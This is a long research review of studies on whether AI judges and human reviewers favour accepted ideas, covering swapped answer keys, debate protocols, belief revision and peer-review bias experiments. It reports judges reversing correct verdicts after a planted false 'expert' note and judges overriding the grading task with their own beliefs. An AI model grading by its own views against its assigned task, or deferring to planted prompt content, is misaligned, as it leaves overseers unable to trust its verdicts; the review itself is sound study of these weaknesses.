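| Prompt | Gap on science questions, random swaps | Gap on science questions, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Chain of thought, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

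Chain of thought reduced the content effect on syllogisms in most models, but here it made GPT-4o worse when the key was absurd. The 66-point gap puts its accuracy with false keys below 34 percent, worse than guessing. The researchers read 50 cases that GPT-4o judged correctly without chain of thought but incorrectly with it, and in all of them the reasoning appealed to outside knowledge. In one, the key gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell, an actor, and the candidate gave the same answer. GPT-4o wrote that the key was wrong and that the enemy is Shere Khan, then marked the candidate incorrect. Writing out the premises of a syllogism keeps a model on the argument, but writing about a false key lets it recall the truth.

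Training a model to reason had a different effect from asking it to, but it did not reliably help either. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap fell only from 44.3 to 40.0.

### Isn't it sensible to reject a false key?

A human marker who found Bing Russell in the answer key would suspect a mistake, so a judge that refuses to mark by such a key may be showing good sense. Lee and colleagues reply that the job is to assess the candidate answer against the reference, whatever the judge believes. That is right if the task is to check whether the answer matches the key. But when the task is to decide whether the answer is true, the key is only one piece of evidence, and a judge with good reason to think the key wrong should say so. We can't assess the verdict without knowing which question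 the judge had to answer, just as we can't assess the reviewer's rating of a hypothesis without knowing whether it was for strength, probability or promise.

The judges were asked whether an answer matched the reference, so their results are hard to defend as sensible grading. GPT-4o's gap on science questions was 34 points even when it was explicitly told to rely only on the reference. With the standard prompt, it also rejected most of the true answers, which a grader correcting a misprint in the reference would accept. Qwen-2.5-72B is easier to defend on these grounds, because it tended to accept the true answers.

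The design of the task is partly at fault. The judges could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", so they had no way to grade by the reference answer and also report that it looked wrong. A developer who added that option would get usable grades and a list of suspect reference answers.

Following the key matters most when the key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. This is most likely for facts that change quickly, and it is reassuring that the gaps were small there. Long-settled facts that new evidence overturns are more worrying. Judges held most firmly to stable scientific knowledge, so they might resist a key that records a real revision of that knowledge as much as they resist a false one. The study doesn't test this, because all its swaps were artificial.

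### A different result for GPT-5.2

GPT-5's scores suggest that developers had nearly solved the problem by August 2025. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic in *Task Matters*, partly because of their results for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December.

They asked six models the same questions in several wordings to find beliefs that each model held consistently. For each belief, they prepared one passage that supported it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradicting passage might say that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one might say that a dance party did. The models then answered multiple-choice questions under different instructions.

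When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones, the largest gap among the six models. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2 percent with a supporting passage, 71.8 percent with an absurd one and 33.7 percent with a plausible contrary one. So under both instructions, GPT-5.2 relied on the source it was told not to use.

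The 31-point loss on the passage test may not contradict GPT-5's loss of about 2 points on the swapped-reference test, because the tests measure different things. In the swapped-reference test, the model compares a candidate with a short reference and accepts or rejects it. In the passage test, the model has to work out an answer from a longer text, explain it and choose among four options. When Sun and colleagues asked only for a sentence to be copied from the passage, a conflict with belief made little difference. Comparing a candidate with a reference is closer to copying than to answering a question, so one model could do well on the swapped-reference test and badly on the passage test. The models also differ, and neither study ran both tests on the same one. Giving GPT-5.2 the swapped references would show whether the results disagree.

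Sun and colleagues tested one model as a judge, GPT-4o, on only 50 answers. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.90. In one disagreement, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The model being graded had repeated a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked this incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the answer agreed with the reference that home treatment was possible. Most people would want an AI system to object to that advice, but it should not do so through a grade meant to measure agreement with the reference.

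Sun and colleagues suggest that more advanced judges may be more biased by their own knowledge, and cite GPT-5.2's steep drop on the questions about memory. That drop suggests the opposite, because it came from trusting the supplied text too much, and a judge with that fault would be more likely to follow a false answer key. The 31-point drop on passage questions supports their worry better, but it isn't a test of judging.

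They also found that repeating the passage several times made models more likely to use it when they should, without distracting them much when they should have relied on memory. Repeating the reference in a judge's prompt might help too, and would be easy to try.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A judge can also accept a bad argument because it knows the answer is right. Researchers who study model judges call this "fallacy oversight". It resembles accepting an invalid syllogism because the conclusion is true.

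*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests whether model judges overlook bad reasoning when the answer is right. It uses 500 mathematics and science questions from CALM, an earlier collection of tests for biased judging. Each question comes with two responses that reach the right answer, one clearer than the other. The judge picks the better response, then sees the pair again after the clearer response has been rewritten to ruin its reasoning but keep its answer. The judge should now prefer the other response, so the test counts an unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw. To account for chance, the researchers subtract the share of verdicts that change when a judge sees the same pair twice.

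This count overstates how often judges overlook flaws. A judge that preferred the less clear response from the start should stay with it after the rewrite, but the test counts that as an overlooked flaw too. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs shows roughly how often this happened, and the last column below subtracts that estimate.

| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100, as reported | Preferred the less clear response from the start, per 100 | Overlooked flaws per 100, corrected estimate |
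|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On either count, the judges of 2026 overlook far fewer flaws than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. They are not clearly better than GPT-4o, which already overlooked almost none.

The test is also very easy. One question asks for the price of a pen that costs a dollar less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a four-dollar book. The wrecked solution reaches the answer through unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. These models missed only 1 to 12 flaws per 100 before any correction. A judge evidently doesn't need to reason at length to notice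 such nonsense, particularly with a sound solution beside it.

Missing steps are harder to notice than absurd ones. *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical proofs, describes a model that concluded something was "controlled" because it was "operational" and had "dispensers". The problem contained a rule linking these, but the proof never cited it. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language models used as judges accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to a preference for what sounds plausible over what follows logically. But the judges could have taken the missing rule from the problem, so they filled a gap, though not necessarily from their own beliefs. In a scientific argument, where many premises go unstated, a judge might fill gaps more readily in a familiar explanation than in an unfamiliar one.

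Whether a judge is wrong to overlook bad reasoning again depends on the task. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct, without checking the steps, so flawed reasoning can accompany a correct answer. A judge asked to assess only the answer is wrong to reject a correct one because the reasoning is flawed. Lukassen and colleagues asked for the better response overall, considering accuracy, depth and other qualities, so the reasoning did count in their test.

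### When someone else supplies the expectation

The judges in the swapped-reference test gave too little weight to their prompt, but the judges with tools in the study by Brown and colleagues, described earlier, gave theirs too much and deferred to a false note from a supposed expert. The expectation came from the note rather than from the judges, but the study still tests the common hope that biased judges will correct themselves if they can look at the evidence.

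These judges could run code, query databases and open files. Each judged about 980 pieces of work with and without a note that contradicted its original verdict. The table combines the results from all five datasets.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed (%) | Accuracy without a note (%) | Accuracy if only correct verdicts get a contrary note (%) | Accuracy if every verdict gets a contrary note (%) |
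|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38 | 76.3 | 47.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 70.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 72.1 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 75.1 |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes but the least accurate when the notes targeted its correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 looks the most robust, but it produced the work in two of the datasets and may have favoured its own output. Rates varied widely between datasets, and Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of 47 correct verdicts on one set of database tasks.

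In one case, an AI system had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records, checked several of them and found no problems. It then marked the work as a failure because the expert had said it was unsuccessful. Most of the two Claude models' reversals followed this pattern. These models also reversed more verdicts when they investigated for longer, although difficult cases might cause both longer investigations and more reversals.

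Deferring to an expert isn't always irrational. Suppose a judge is right 76 percent of the time, an expert is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the judge is right only about 14 percent of the time:

(0.76 × 0.05) / (0.76 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.95) = 0.14

A judge that knew only these averages should defer. But a judge that had just counted 200 records in the right place had much better evidence than its average accuracy suggests, and it had no way to confirm that the expert existed. The notes also led the judge to correct some mistakes, so accuracy is higher in the last column than in the one before it. About a third of these corrections came from a useful check the judge had skipped the first time.

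The most effective remedy tested was a one-line warning that any earlier verdict in the prompt might be unreliable. With the warning, Sonnet 4.6's rate of reversing correct verdicts fell from 18 to 5 percent, but its rate of correcting wrong ones also fell, from 30 to 12 percent. A general warning to distrust the prompt would presumably make a judge worse at following an answer key, and a general instruction to trust the prompt would leave it more exposed to false notes. The instructions therefore have to specify which parts of the prompt are authoritative and which are someone's opinion.

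The wording of the opinion also matters. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.6 marked which errors from a list a piece of work contained. It marked 46 to 65 percent of the errors it had not marked before when it was told in a note that the work contained the listed errors, compared with 22 to 24 percent when it was asked to check for them.

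## Can evidence and argument move a model judge away from the prevailing view?

The judges in the previous section had an answer key. Many questions have no key, because informed people disagree or because the answer should change as evidence comes in. A judge of these questions has to weigh what it reads and sometimes give up its first answer.

### Giving up an earlier answer

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models revise an answer when they should. Each of their 900 conversations begins with general rules about invented things, for example that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. The model must then answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the information so far supports a hypothesis, such as that the Zibber is made of titanium. New facts arrive one at a time, and the model answers again after each. Some facts support the hypothesis,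 while others defeat it, for example by making the Zibber an exception to the rule. A program computes the correct answer at each step.

The conversations use two types of reasoning. Default reasoning follows a chain of rules that hold unless something overrides them. Some of the default reasoning conversations include experts of unequal reliability who contradict each other. In inheritance reasoning, a property passes from a class to its subclasses unless a fact blocks it.

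To measure bias, Sadhu and colleagues took the cases where a model's last answer was "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after an opposing one. The table shows both accuracies as percentages for some of the models, with the gap in percentage points (calculated before rounding).

| Model | Default: supporting fact | Default: opposing fact | Gap | Inheritance: supporting fact | Inheritance: opposing fact | Gap |
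|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 66.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67.0 | 91.8 | 62.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 8.8 | 93.5 | 68.6 | 24.9 |

The study covers nine models, one with its thinking mode both on and off. Models did significantly worse after opposing facts in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type that could be tested. One of those 17 drops is the 0.8-point gap in the table, which is too small to matter.

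Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap as confirmation bias. But a preference for answering "yes" would also produce a gap, because in every case they compare, the model had already answered "yes". The right answer is normally still "yes" after a supporting fact and "no" after an opposing one. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore be right in the first situation and wrong in the second, whatever it had said before. GPT-5.1 comes very close to this pattern on default reasoning, scoring 97.0 percent after supporting facts and 3.5 percent after opposing ones.

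The reverse case, in which a model has answered "no" and a new fact supports the hypothesis, would separate the two explanations. A model that tends to keep its earlier answer would stay at "no", whereas a model biased toward "yes" would switch easily. Sadhu and colleagues left these cases out of the analysis, and their other figures only partly separate the explanations. GPT-5.1 correctly abandoned "yes" 71 percent of the time on inheritance problems, so it doesn't answer "yes" regardless of the task, though it might fall back on "yes" when a problem is hard. On default reasoning, its previous answer was "yes" before 1,270 supporting facts, compared with 849 for the thinking version of Qwen3-32B in the same conversations. A bias toward "yes" would explain the difference, but so would a failure to drop an earlier "yes".

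In some of the errors, the model may have revised its answer, but not far enough. On default reasoning, GPT-5-mini gave the right answer after only 20 percent of the opposing facts, but when asked how those facts affected the hypothesis, it answered "weaken" 95 percent of the time. It may often have moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the right answer was "no", and "unknown" was scored as fully wrong.

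With thinking turned on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on default reasoning rose from 31 to 87 percent after opposing facts and fell by about 10 points after supporting facts. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but its accuracy on the same problems was 67 points lower after opposing facts than after supporting ones. When the researchers asked about the effect of each fact before asking for the verdict, this gap grew from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B without thinking, and a Gemma model that had shown no gap developed one of 26 points.

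The things in these conversations are invented, so a model's training text favours neither answer. The "belief" that the model fails to revise is a word it produced a moment earlier. The study therefore shows that models can be slow to change an answer, but not that they are slow to abandon accepted ideas.

### Weighing published results

A yes-or-no answer can also hide a large change in confidence, because a judge whose confidence falls from 95 to 60 percent still answers "yes". Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* by asking for probabilities.

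The researchers built 96,000 hypotheses from real biological data on the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cells. An experiment had tested each hypothesis directly, but the researchers withheld that result from the model. The model received up to 16 related results, for example from similar drugs or other cells, and gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. To track how the probability changed as evidence accumulated, the researchers asked for it on a subset of the hypotheses with no results, with one, with two, and so on up to 16.

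The models' probabilities were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that, although they were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. Their main fault was that their probabilities were too low, given that half of the hypotheses were true. This may be a reasonable response to an artificial test rather than scepticism towards new claims, since a drug chosen at random has no effect on most genes. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their probabilities somewhat but made their rankings worse.

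To measure how far each result moved a model, Igoe and colleagues used the weight of evidence, in units called decibans:

weight = 10 × log₁₀ (odds after the result / odds before it)

A result that doubles the odds, such as by raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.67, has a weight of 3 decibans, whatever the model's starting probability. On average, supporting results raised every model's probability, opposing results lowered it, and inconclusive ones changed it little. These shifts were in the right direction, but upward and downward shifts may not have been equally large.

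Overall, the models moved too far in response to evidence. Igoe and colleagues divided the change in how often the hypotheses turned out to be true by the weight a model gave to the evidence. The ratio should be 1. It was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B without thinking, and higher but still below 1 for the two frontier models. At 0.13, a result that takes the model from 50 to 91 percent should on average have taken it only to 57 percent. Training an open model with a reward for accurate probabilities raised the ratio to 0.89.

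The order of the evidence affected the models' judgments, though it should not have. One of the trained models gave about 1 deciban more weight to evidence that came early, enough to turn an even chance into 56 percent. When a model wrote out its reasoning, the extra weight on early evidence fell by about half a deciban. The models also combined results inconsistently. A supporting result and an opposing one should together carry a weight equal to the sum of their separate weights, but Qwen3-30B without thinking missed that sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost six in the odds.

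This overreaction seems to contradict the failure to revise in DERELAB. The kind of answer explains part of the difference, since a large fall in probability need not change a "yes" to a "no". The hypotheses matter too. Little training text covers one drug's effect on one gene in one cell line, so a model has no strong prior about it. A model that overreacts to evidence on such questions might still underreact when the evidence contradicts something it learned from thousands of documents.

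### Judges who favour one side whoever argues

Debate offers a stronger test, because the judge is given the best case for each side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a human or a weaker model decides who is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. The method can work only if the judge bases its decision on the arguments rather than on the side it favoured from the start.

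*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two Llama models and a small Mistral model. The models often called a question debatable when they answered it directly, but they usually declared fewer ties when they compared two written answers or judged a debate. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, the judges tended to side with "no".

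Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges kept their initial stance whoever was debating, because each judge called ties at about the same rate with different debaters. But similar tie rates don't establish this, since a judge could call ties a fifth of the time with every pair of debaters and still choose different winners. The researchers also didn't ask the judges for their own views before the debates.

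Better evidence comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They began with 300 questions without a factual answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They measured the prior beliefs of four debating models by asking each question five times, taking the most common answer, and checking it against reworded versions. They dropped every question that any of the four answered inconsistently, which left 145. The debaters won more often when they argued for their prior beliefs.

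The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, heard each question many times with different debaters. Its more frequent verdict made up 84.5 percent of the total when the debaters wrote at the same time and 85.9 percent when they took turns. Coin tosses would have given about 60 percent. With a single adviser, the figure was 77.7 percent. Each of the four models advised once for each side, so a judge that always accepted the advice would have split its verdicts evenly. The judge must therefore have rejected at least 55 percent of the arguments for the side it favoured less.

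Carro and colleagues (2025) attribute this steadiness largely to the judge's prior beliefs, but they did not measure those beliefs. The favoured side may instead have had the better arguments. Some moral questions have an answer that is easier to defend, and dropping the questions on which models wavered probably raised the share of such questions.

### Debates with a right answer

When one side of a debate is right, researchers can test whether the debate corrects the judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did this with 121 claims about Covid, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They surveyed people's beliefs about the pandemic and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of vaccines and masks. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, then either followed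 a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, and then rated the claim again.

Debate raised the accuracy of mainstream judges from 64 to 71 percent and of sceptics from 62 to 69 percent. A single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, slightly lowered overall accuracy. When a wrong adviser contradicted human judges who had started with the right answer, about half of them abandoned it.

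Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time and the small Qwen2.5-7B 70.7 percent, about the same as people. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5 percent when the researchers gave it a human judge's background and Covid beliefs and told the debaters what these were. All these figures were measured after the debate, so they don't show how far the models moved. In a further test, which added claims about climate, a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced both models' accuracy, and debate was less risky.

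Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared judges' answers before and after a debate more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. In all, 507 people took part across five experiments. The researchers grouped them by whether their general belief about the topic was right, and aimed for groups of equal size. In the basic version, a judge chose a statement and gave a confidence rating, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Another experiment replaced the debate with a single adviser, and people's accuracy did not improve. The table shows the results for people who judged alone and for models without any assigned belief.

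| Judge | Right before the debate (%) | Right after the debate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −24.8 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The study's title overstates the contrast between people and models. People began with many more errors, so they had more to correct. Debate removed 28 percent of people's errors and 37 percent of GPT-5.2's, and all the larger models were still far more accurate than people afterwards. Gemma-3-4B is a clearer failure, because its accuracy fell from nearly three quarters after it read the arguments.

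Testing models that start out right reveals little about whether a debate can correct a mistaken judge, so the researchers also wrote a true or false general belief into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4 percent before the debates to 93.4 percent after them with the true belief, but fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with the false one. The same debates moved the two versions further apart, like the students in the 1979 experiment on capital punishment. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent with the true belief and raising it from 11 to 21 percent with the false one. When both sides argued, the model could pick the arguments that suited its instructions.

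Not every model behaved like this. With the false belief assigned, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while that of GPT-5.2, which had improved most without an assigned belief, fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. A model that keeps to a false belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions, so these results are a poor guide to beliefs acquired in training.

Discussion among several model judges didn't reliably help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up right answers 25.8 percent of the time and corrected wrong ones 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models, they gave up right answers 11.1 percent of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8 percent of the time, and accuracy rose by 6 points during the discussion. Mixing models may therefore help outvoted judges keep right answers, at least in large panels.

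### Is a model's prior the prevailing view?

A model's prior, the answer or probability it gives before it receives the evidence, often matches the prevailing view because models are trained on text in which that view is common. But several of these studies separate the prior from the prevailing view.

Some priors don't reflect a prevailing view. In DERELAB, the prior is the model's last answer about an invented object. In the tests with assigned beliefs or personas, it comes from the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave steady verdicts on moral dilemmas that may divide people evenly. When a model gives a low probability to a drug's effect on a gene, it is probably applying general knowledge about drugs, since hardly anyone has an opinion about that effect.

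The prevailing view among specialists can also differ from the public's. On the little-known developments in the 2026 study, people chose the true statement 41 percent of the time, while most of the larger models chose it at least 85 percent of the time. The models' priors matched the specialists' account rather than the public's impression. On subjects where the training text often repeats a popular mistake, a model's prior might match the public's view instead. A model's prior also stops changing when its training ends, so it can reflect a view that specialists have since abandoned.

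None of the debate results shows whether a good argument could move a judge away from a prevailing view that is wrong. In the two studies with right answers, the right answer is the one specialists accept. Fact-checkers took the Covid answers from scientific articles, and the statements about technology are settled facts. A judge that never departed from the specialists' view would therefore score 100 percent. When debate raises accuracy in these studies, it moves the judge towards the prevailing view.

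None of these six studies compares equally supported claims that differ in popularity, which would be the most direct test of whether popularity itself makes a model harder to move. Weight of evidence would suit this test, because the same study should shift the odds by the same factor wherever the judge starts. In the earlier worked example, a favourable result was worth 5.5 decibans, but an evaluator who counted the prior twice gave it only 3.3. If a model judge gave 5.5 decibans to results that favour popular claims and 3.3 to identical results that favour unpopular ones, it would also be counting the prior twice.

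It is difficult to vary a view's popularity without also varying the evidence for it. Comparing real claims doesn't separate the two, because popular claims usually became popular by having more evidence. Stating in the prompt that most experts agree would test the bandwagon effect, not what the model learned in training. Researchers could instead train copies of a small model on invented documents that all describe the same experiment. For half of the copies, nine in ten documents would endorse one interpretation, and for the other half, nine in ten would endorse the rival interpretation. The documents would have to make clear that the endorsements all repeat a single source, because otherwise a model could reasonably treat nine endorsements as nine pieces of evidence.

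## How far do human raters favour hypotheses that fit accepted ideas?

An AI evaluator that favours accepted ideas may only be matching the people whose judgements it learned from. We can't tell how much bias the model adds without knowing how strongly people favour accepted ideas.

A reviewer may turn down the hypothesis about the gut bacterium and Parkinson's disease because she has a rival theory, because she has no theory of her own but trusts what most specialists think, or because she finds the idea quite promising but doesn't want to spend money on something that will probably fail. These reasons are hard to tell apart in practice, because most scientists share most of their field's views and unorthodox ideas are usually risky.

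### One manuscript with opposite results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short paper to 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists often used rewards to change what people do. Critics had begun to argue that rewarding children for a task makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists strongly denied. The short paper described an invented experiment on this question, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles.

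In one version, the results after the rewards stopped supported the behaviourists. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of the rewarded children and a group who had played with the puzzles without rewards, so the same graph supported the critics. A third version had no results, and two more had ambiguous results with discussions that favoured opposite sides. Sixty-seven reviewers replied, 12 to 14 for each version. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the share who noticed a mistake in the paper.

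| | Supports behaviourism | Contradicts it | No results | Mixed, favourable discussion | Mixed, critical discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Noticed the mistake (%) | 25 | 71 | 36 | 54 | 29 |

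Reviewers rated identical methods 1.8 points lower when the results contradicted behaviourism. This is a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, but the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few reviewers. The paper's confidence interval of 0.34 to 3.78 is wrongly centred on the test statistic (2.06) instead of the difference. The correct interval runs from just above zero to about 3.5 points.

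The mistake was an accident. The paper said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome ones. This is the uneven scrutiny that Kelly describes in his example of Cebes.

Both versions reported a clear difference between the groups, so a general preference for positive findings can't explain the gap. But reviewers also rejected papers with ambiguous results, whichever side the discussion favoured, so they cared about whether results were clear as well as whether they were welcome. In their publication recommendations, they treated the version without results about as well as the one with welcome results. Unwelcome results therefore seem to have hurt the paper's chances more than welcome results helped them.

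The experiment's two main weaknesses are that Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for and that he had no comparison group of critics. Reviewers of the same version also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.03 for methods and 0.30 for the recommendation, although they had predicted about 0.7 for both. Another dozen reviewers could therefore easily have given a different average.

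### Replications, large and small

Emerson and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind in 2010 with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, the reviewers read one of two versions of a clinical trial, one reporting a positive finding and the other reporting no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, rated the methods higher and detected fewer errors. The pattern is close to Mahoney's, but these reviewers favoured positive findings, which are not always the ones that fit accepted ideas. A trial that finds no difference may fit them too, for example if most surgeons already doubt the treatment.

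In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people what they expected a study to find before giving them a report of it. People whose expectations matched the findings rated the methods more highly. They also rated the findings as more obvious, important and interesting.

The effect is not always large. In a 2020 field experiment with a preregistered analysis, Elson, Huff and Utz submitted dummy contributions to a psychology conference. Reviewers showed only a small preference for statistically significant results and none for original studies over replications. According to Discover, the few earlier experiments with similar designs generally found larger effects. Small experiments are easier to publish when their results are striking, so the early literature may exaggerate the bias.

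Emerson's and Elson's teams varied whether a study found an effect, and Masnick and Zimmerman compared a study's result with the reader's own guess. None of these replications tests resistance to unorthodox theories.

### Raters who disagree with most scientists

Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiment comes closest to separating a rater's own view from the field's. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 of the parapsychologists (38 percent) and 39 of the sceptics (30 percent) replied. Each read a report of an invented telepathy experiment and answered nine questions on a seven-point scale. The report described either good or bad methods, which differed in such things as how the experimenters randomised the trials and kept the sender and receiver apart. Its results were either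 positive or negative, except that some parapsychologists received a report without results.

Both groups gave better ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their own views. Most scientists reject telepathy, so a preference for the prevailing view would have led both groups to favour negative results. The parapsychologists favoured positive ones, which is good evidence that people favour their own view even when it is unpopular.

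The sceptics' ratings depended somewhat more on the result than the parapsychologists' did. Raters may favour a result more when it fits most scientists' views as well as their own, or the sceptics may have been surer of their opinion. The difference might also be chance, since it was only marginally significant and only about ten sceptics read each version.

The readers' written comments did not match their scores very well. Most comments were negative, and the well-designed experiments did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones. The sceptics criticised the well-designed experiments less than the badly designed ones, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. Perhaps some sceptics gave a well-designed experiment a low score because of its result, then found little to criticise in its methods.

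*Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) provides further evidence of confirmation bias among psychologists. The effects of topic and conclusion call for different interpretations. An experimenter can test whether ratings depend on the conclusion by keeping the methods fixed and reversing the result, as Mahoney did. But readers may have a legitimate reason to rate a study lower because of its topic, since some topics have a much worse record of producing findings that last.

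### Novelty in grant proposals

These experiments used finished studies, but funders have to judge ideas before anyone tests them. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied such judgements in a real competition for research on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals. Each of 142 faculty members at the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research". The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

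A librarian gave each proposal the standard keywords used to index medical papers. To measure novelty, the researchers calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles, and ranked the proposals from least to most novel.

Moving from the bottom of this ranking to the top lowered the predicted score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

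This result is less secure than random assignment would suggest, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty. Novel proposals may therefore have differed from the others in quality. To address this, they adjusted for the topic, the author's publication record, the number of references and other features. This limited the analysis to 689 of the 2,130 scores, which at 14 evaluators per proposal means only about 50 proposals, a small number for so many adjustments. Without any adjustments, the drop was 0.25 points and indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate generally grew as they added controls. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may have worse prospects.

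The random assignment does support a different finding, that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own area of research. The difference between the closest and the most distant proposals was about one point. This doesn't rule out that scientists favour work like their own, because people who work on the same subject may disagree about it, and a specialist can see problems that an outsider would miss.

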